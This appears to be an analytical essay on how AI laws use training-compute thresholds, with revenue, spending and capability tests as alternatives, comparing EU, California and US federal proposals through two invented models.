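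Jefferson Public Radio also reports a proposal to shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, but this change would not affect models below the threshold.

### Capable models below the threshold

Training methods have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months in the years up to 2023. The American executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. If the same pace continued after that, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations that month would take only about 4.4 × 10^24 operations in October 2026, which is below even the EU threshold.

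This calculation is rough, because Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The estimate also concerns how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same trend. But even at the slowest pace in the range, a developer could reach the same performance with about a sixth of the compute.

The most capable model isn't always the one that took the most compute to train, even within one company. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had apparently found it could improve its models with less compute through post-training than through a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because post-training would soon require a lot of compute too.

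### Ordinary models above it

A fixed threshold also catches more and more unremarkable models. By April 2024, Epoch AI had confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's lower threshold. At the price Heim and Koessler use, that much computing costs about $70,000.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. That is more than the 33 models that Epoch AI could identify above Europe's threshold in mid-2025. Many of the models above California's threshold would be years behind the best ones by then.

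Both errors grow at the same time, and changing the threshold can't reduce both. Raising it exempts the ordinary models but misses more of the efficient ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

### The case against compute, and the replies

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the first complaint early and in detail in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a number written into law. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger open model from 2023. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. Hooker also observed that no model then in use exceeded the American order's threshold, so governments were betting that danger would appear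 at a scale nobody had reached.

Lennart Heim replies, in an argument he developed with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown in 2023, that efficiency also helps the leading developers. When methods improve, a small developer can match last year's best model, but a large one can use the same methods with far more compute to build a more capable model. New dangers should therefore usually appear first in the models of the developers that use the most compute, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare before small developers can build models with the same dangers.

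Falcon and Llama fit this account well enough, since neither was the most capable model of its time. GPT-5 is harder to explain because it was newer and better than a model that took more compute. Heim's argument still holds for companies, because OpenAI was among the biggest spenders regardless of which model it prioritized. This suggests a company's total resources are a more reliable sign of where new abilities will appear than the compute of any single model.

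Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. A modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities increasingly depend on that software and on the computing used to run the system. Criteria based on a model's characteristics can go out of date quickly, and they doubt that a regulator could easily keep them current. They don't claim that regulating developers is the only way to regulate AI, and they leave out narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

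Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor final measure. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, calls a compute threshold "an excellent initial filter", to be used with exemptions, tiers of duties and tests of what models can do. Heim and Koessler take a similar position. This doesn't fully answer Hooker's criticism, because a filter is useful only if it picks out the dangerous models.

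### Two models to test the remedies

Two invented models show how the proposed remedies differ.

The efficient model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and is one of the most capable in the world. Its developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and an annual research budget of several billion dollars. The costly model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, which cost about $140 million, and is no better than the models other companies had two years earlier. Its developer is a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million that has spent $300 million on development in three years.

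A law concerned with dangerous abilities should cover the efficient model and could safely leave out the costly one.

| Test | Efficient model, large company | Costly model, start-up |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations (EU) | covered | covered, but the start-up may contest it |
| More than 10^26 operations (California) | not covered | covered, with lighter duties |
| More than 10^25 operations and a large company (Anthropic's framework) | covered | not covered |
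| Research spending alone (Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach) | covered | not covered |
| Test of abilities | covered, if somebody tests it | not covered, if somebody tests it |

California's threshold misclassifies both models. The large company may still be a frontier developer because of another model, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on this one.

The EU threshold covers both models, and the Commission then decides which arguments to accept. It considers, among other things, how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25. The start-up's weak model is 20 times over the threshold and the large company's strong one only four times, so this factor favours the large company even though its model is stronger. The start-up would have to rely on its model's poor test results.

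### Changing the number

No threshold can cover the stronger of these two models and exempt the weaker one, because the stronger one took less compute. Updating the threshold is still worthwhile, since a regulator can choose the less harmful error, but the laws and bills differ widely in who may update it.

Erben and colleagues recommend that the European Commission use Article 51(3) of the AI Act to raise the threshold to 10^26. The threshold would then no longer cover the efficient model, and the Commission could include that model only by designating it individually.

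If California's Department of Technology proposed a threshold of 10^25 in its first yearly recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature agreed that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall almost threefold between those dates.

Federal proposals are less flexible. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who calls the powers to make new rules in Anthropic's draft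 "almost nonexistent". A threshold written into the draft would therefore probably stay until Congress passed another law.

The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce change the threshold by regulation, but only to raise it. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others, taking advances in algorithms into account. Those advances are the main reason to lower a threshold. If an efficient model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary would have no power to bring it under the bill.

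The bill requires a review, at least every two years, only of whether to raise the threshold. At Epoch AI's rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall to an eighth in two years.

Raising the threshold can only free developers from duties, so the rule should reassure people who fear that officials would use the threshold against small developers or open models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that the first analysis of the bill he saw called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds.

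A threshold could also move automatically. Hooker suggested defining it by a model's rank among recent releases, and Erben and colleagues considered a tenth of the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a rule of this second kind would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models each year until 2028. But the regulator has to know how much computing the largest run used. If the total is 10^27, the threshold is 10^26, and only the one of the two models that used more computing is covered. If the total is 5 × 10^27, as the growth trend implies, the threshold is 5 × 10^26 and neither model is covered. The present dispute would then be about the threshold itself.

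### Revenue and spending

A company-size test can exempt small developers. It may also catch efficient models, depending on how the law combines it with the compute threshold.

SB 53 applies its revenue test only to companies that have already passed 10^26 operations, so the test never brings in a model that the compute threshold misses. Anthropic praised the bill's focus on large companies when endorsing it. Anthropic's own framework also requires both conditions, but its compute threshold is lower, so the size test decides most cases. This is why the framework gives the right answer for both invented models, though it would be wrong about the start-up's model if that model were dangerous.

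The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, based on compute, revenue and spending:

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | a model above 10^26 operations | reports on models and incidents |
| Large | also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | also a published safety framework, registration and a yearly audit |
| Very large | also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

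The amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. The start-up with the costly model had at most $60 million in revenue over that time, which may be enough, but its $300 million in spending is far too little for the second tier. It would have to file only the basic reports. The efficient model is again below the compute threshold.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill, estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. It supports the spending test because an earlier draft looked only at revenue and would have let a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale train frontier models without duties. The bill only partly fixes this, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as large. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned nothing would still avoid the audit and the safety framework, though it would owe the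 basic reports if its model exceeded 10^26. Requiring only one of the two tests would close the gap, but it would also bring in companies that earn $50 million over three years and spend little on AI development.

Revenue is an especially unreliable threshold when a law measures it separately for each model. Mowshowitz notes that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require large providers to be able to shut their models down, uses a model's past revenue. Every new model would therefore be exempt at release, when nobody yet knows how it behaves in wide use. He expects the sponsors to fix this by using expected revenue or the whole company's revenue.

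The FRONTIER Act's compute definition also has problems. The copy on Representative Trahan's website prints the number as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, though the intended number is obviously 10^26. The definition counts computing for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "substantial modification". But elsewhere in the bill, a substantial modification is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes may involve no training, so it is unclear what computing the developer should add to the total.

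### Regulating the developer

Under a rule based on the developer alone, nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model. The large company would owe duties for all its advanced work, including the efficient model and any models it never releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

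Dean Ball later put a version of the idea into a draft federal statute, published in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. The draft would require developers with high enough annual spending on AI research and development to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. A separate duty to publish a model's intended behaviour would depend on the number of monthly users. A user threshold suits this duty because many people have an interest in how a popular chatbot should behave, even if it is far from the frontier.

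A spending test also needs a rule about what counts, and the FRONTIER Act partly provides one. It includes spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. Companies already have auditors who check spending, while few people can check a count of operations.

The approach is weakest against small developers with strong models. The efficient model's 4 × 10^25 operations cost about $28 million at Heim and Koessler's price. If methods keep improving at Epoch AI's rate, an equally good model would take 5 × 10^24 operations two years later and cost $3.5 million. That is half of a 10^25 compute threshold and far below a $1 billion spending threshold, so a company could train the model without reaching either. Heim's argument that leading developers find new dangers first is somewhat reassuring, but only if governments use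 those two years to prepare.

### Testing what models can do

A direct test of abilities would classify both invented models correctly. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the experts who advised California in 2025 wanted the state to consider risk evaluations and a model's effects after release, as well as its size. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied to large models regardless of their risk.

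Deciding which models to test is difficult. A government can't test them all, and developers may decline if testing is voluntary. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a voluntary framework of evaluations and early access to frontier models. Under that framework, the large company could keep the efficient model out. Tests also come too late for duties that should apply during training.

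If officials kept the benchmark classified, developers couldn't train their models on its questions, and the questions wouldn't give anybody ideas about making weapons. But a developer couldn't predict whether its next model would cross the threshold, and would struggle to challenge a result it wasn't allowed to examine. Other countries couldn't easily adopt the test. A reasonable compromise would be to publish which abilities count and what score triggers duties, but keep the questions secret.

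Even a good test measures a model only under particular conditions, including how much computing the model uses for each answer. The law would have to specify those conditions, and officials would have to update the test as developers and users find new methods.

LawAI's combination of a compute filter with tests seems the most practical of these remedies. A filter set at 10^25 would select both invented models, and the tests would then keep the efficient one under the rules and exempt the other. The EU's presumption already works somewhat like this, except that the provider has to prove that its model is harmless enough to exempt. A model below 10^25 would need another trigger, such as an incident, a worrying public test result or the size of its developer.

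If the number of models above 10^25 rises from 33 in mid-2025 to the 165 that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts for the end of 2028, somebody will have to judge about three new models a month.
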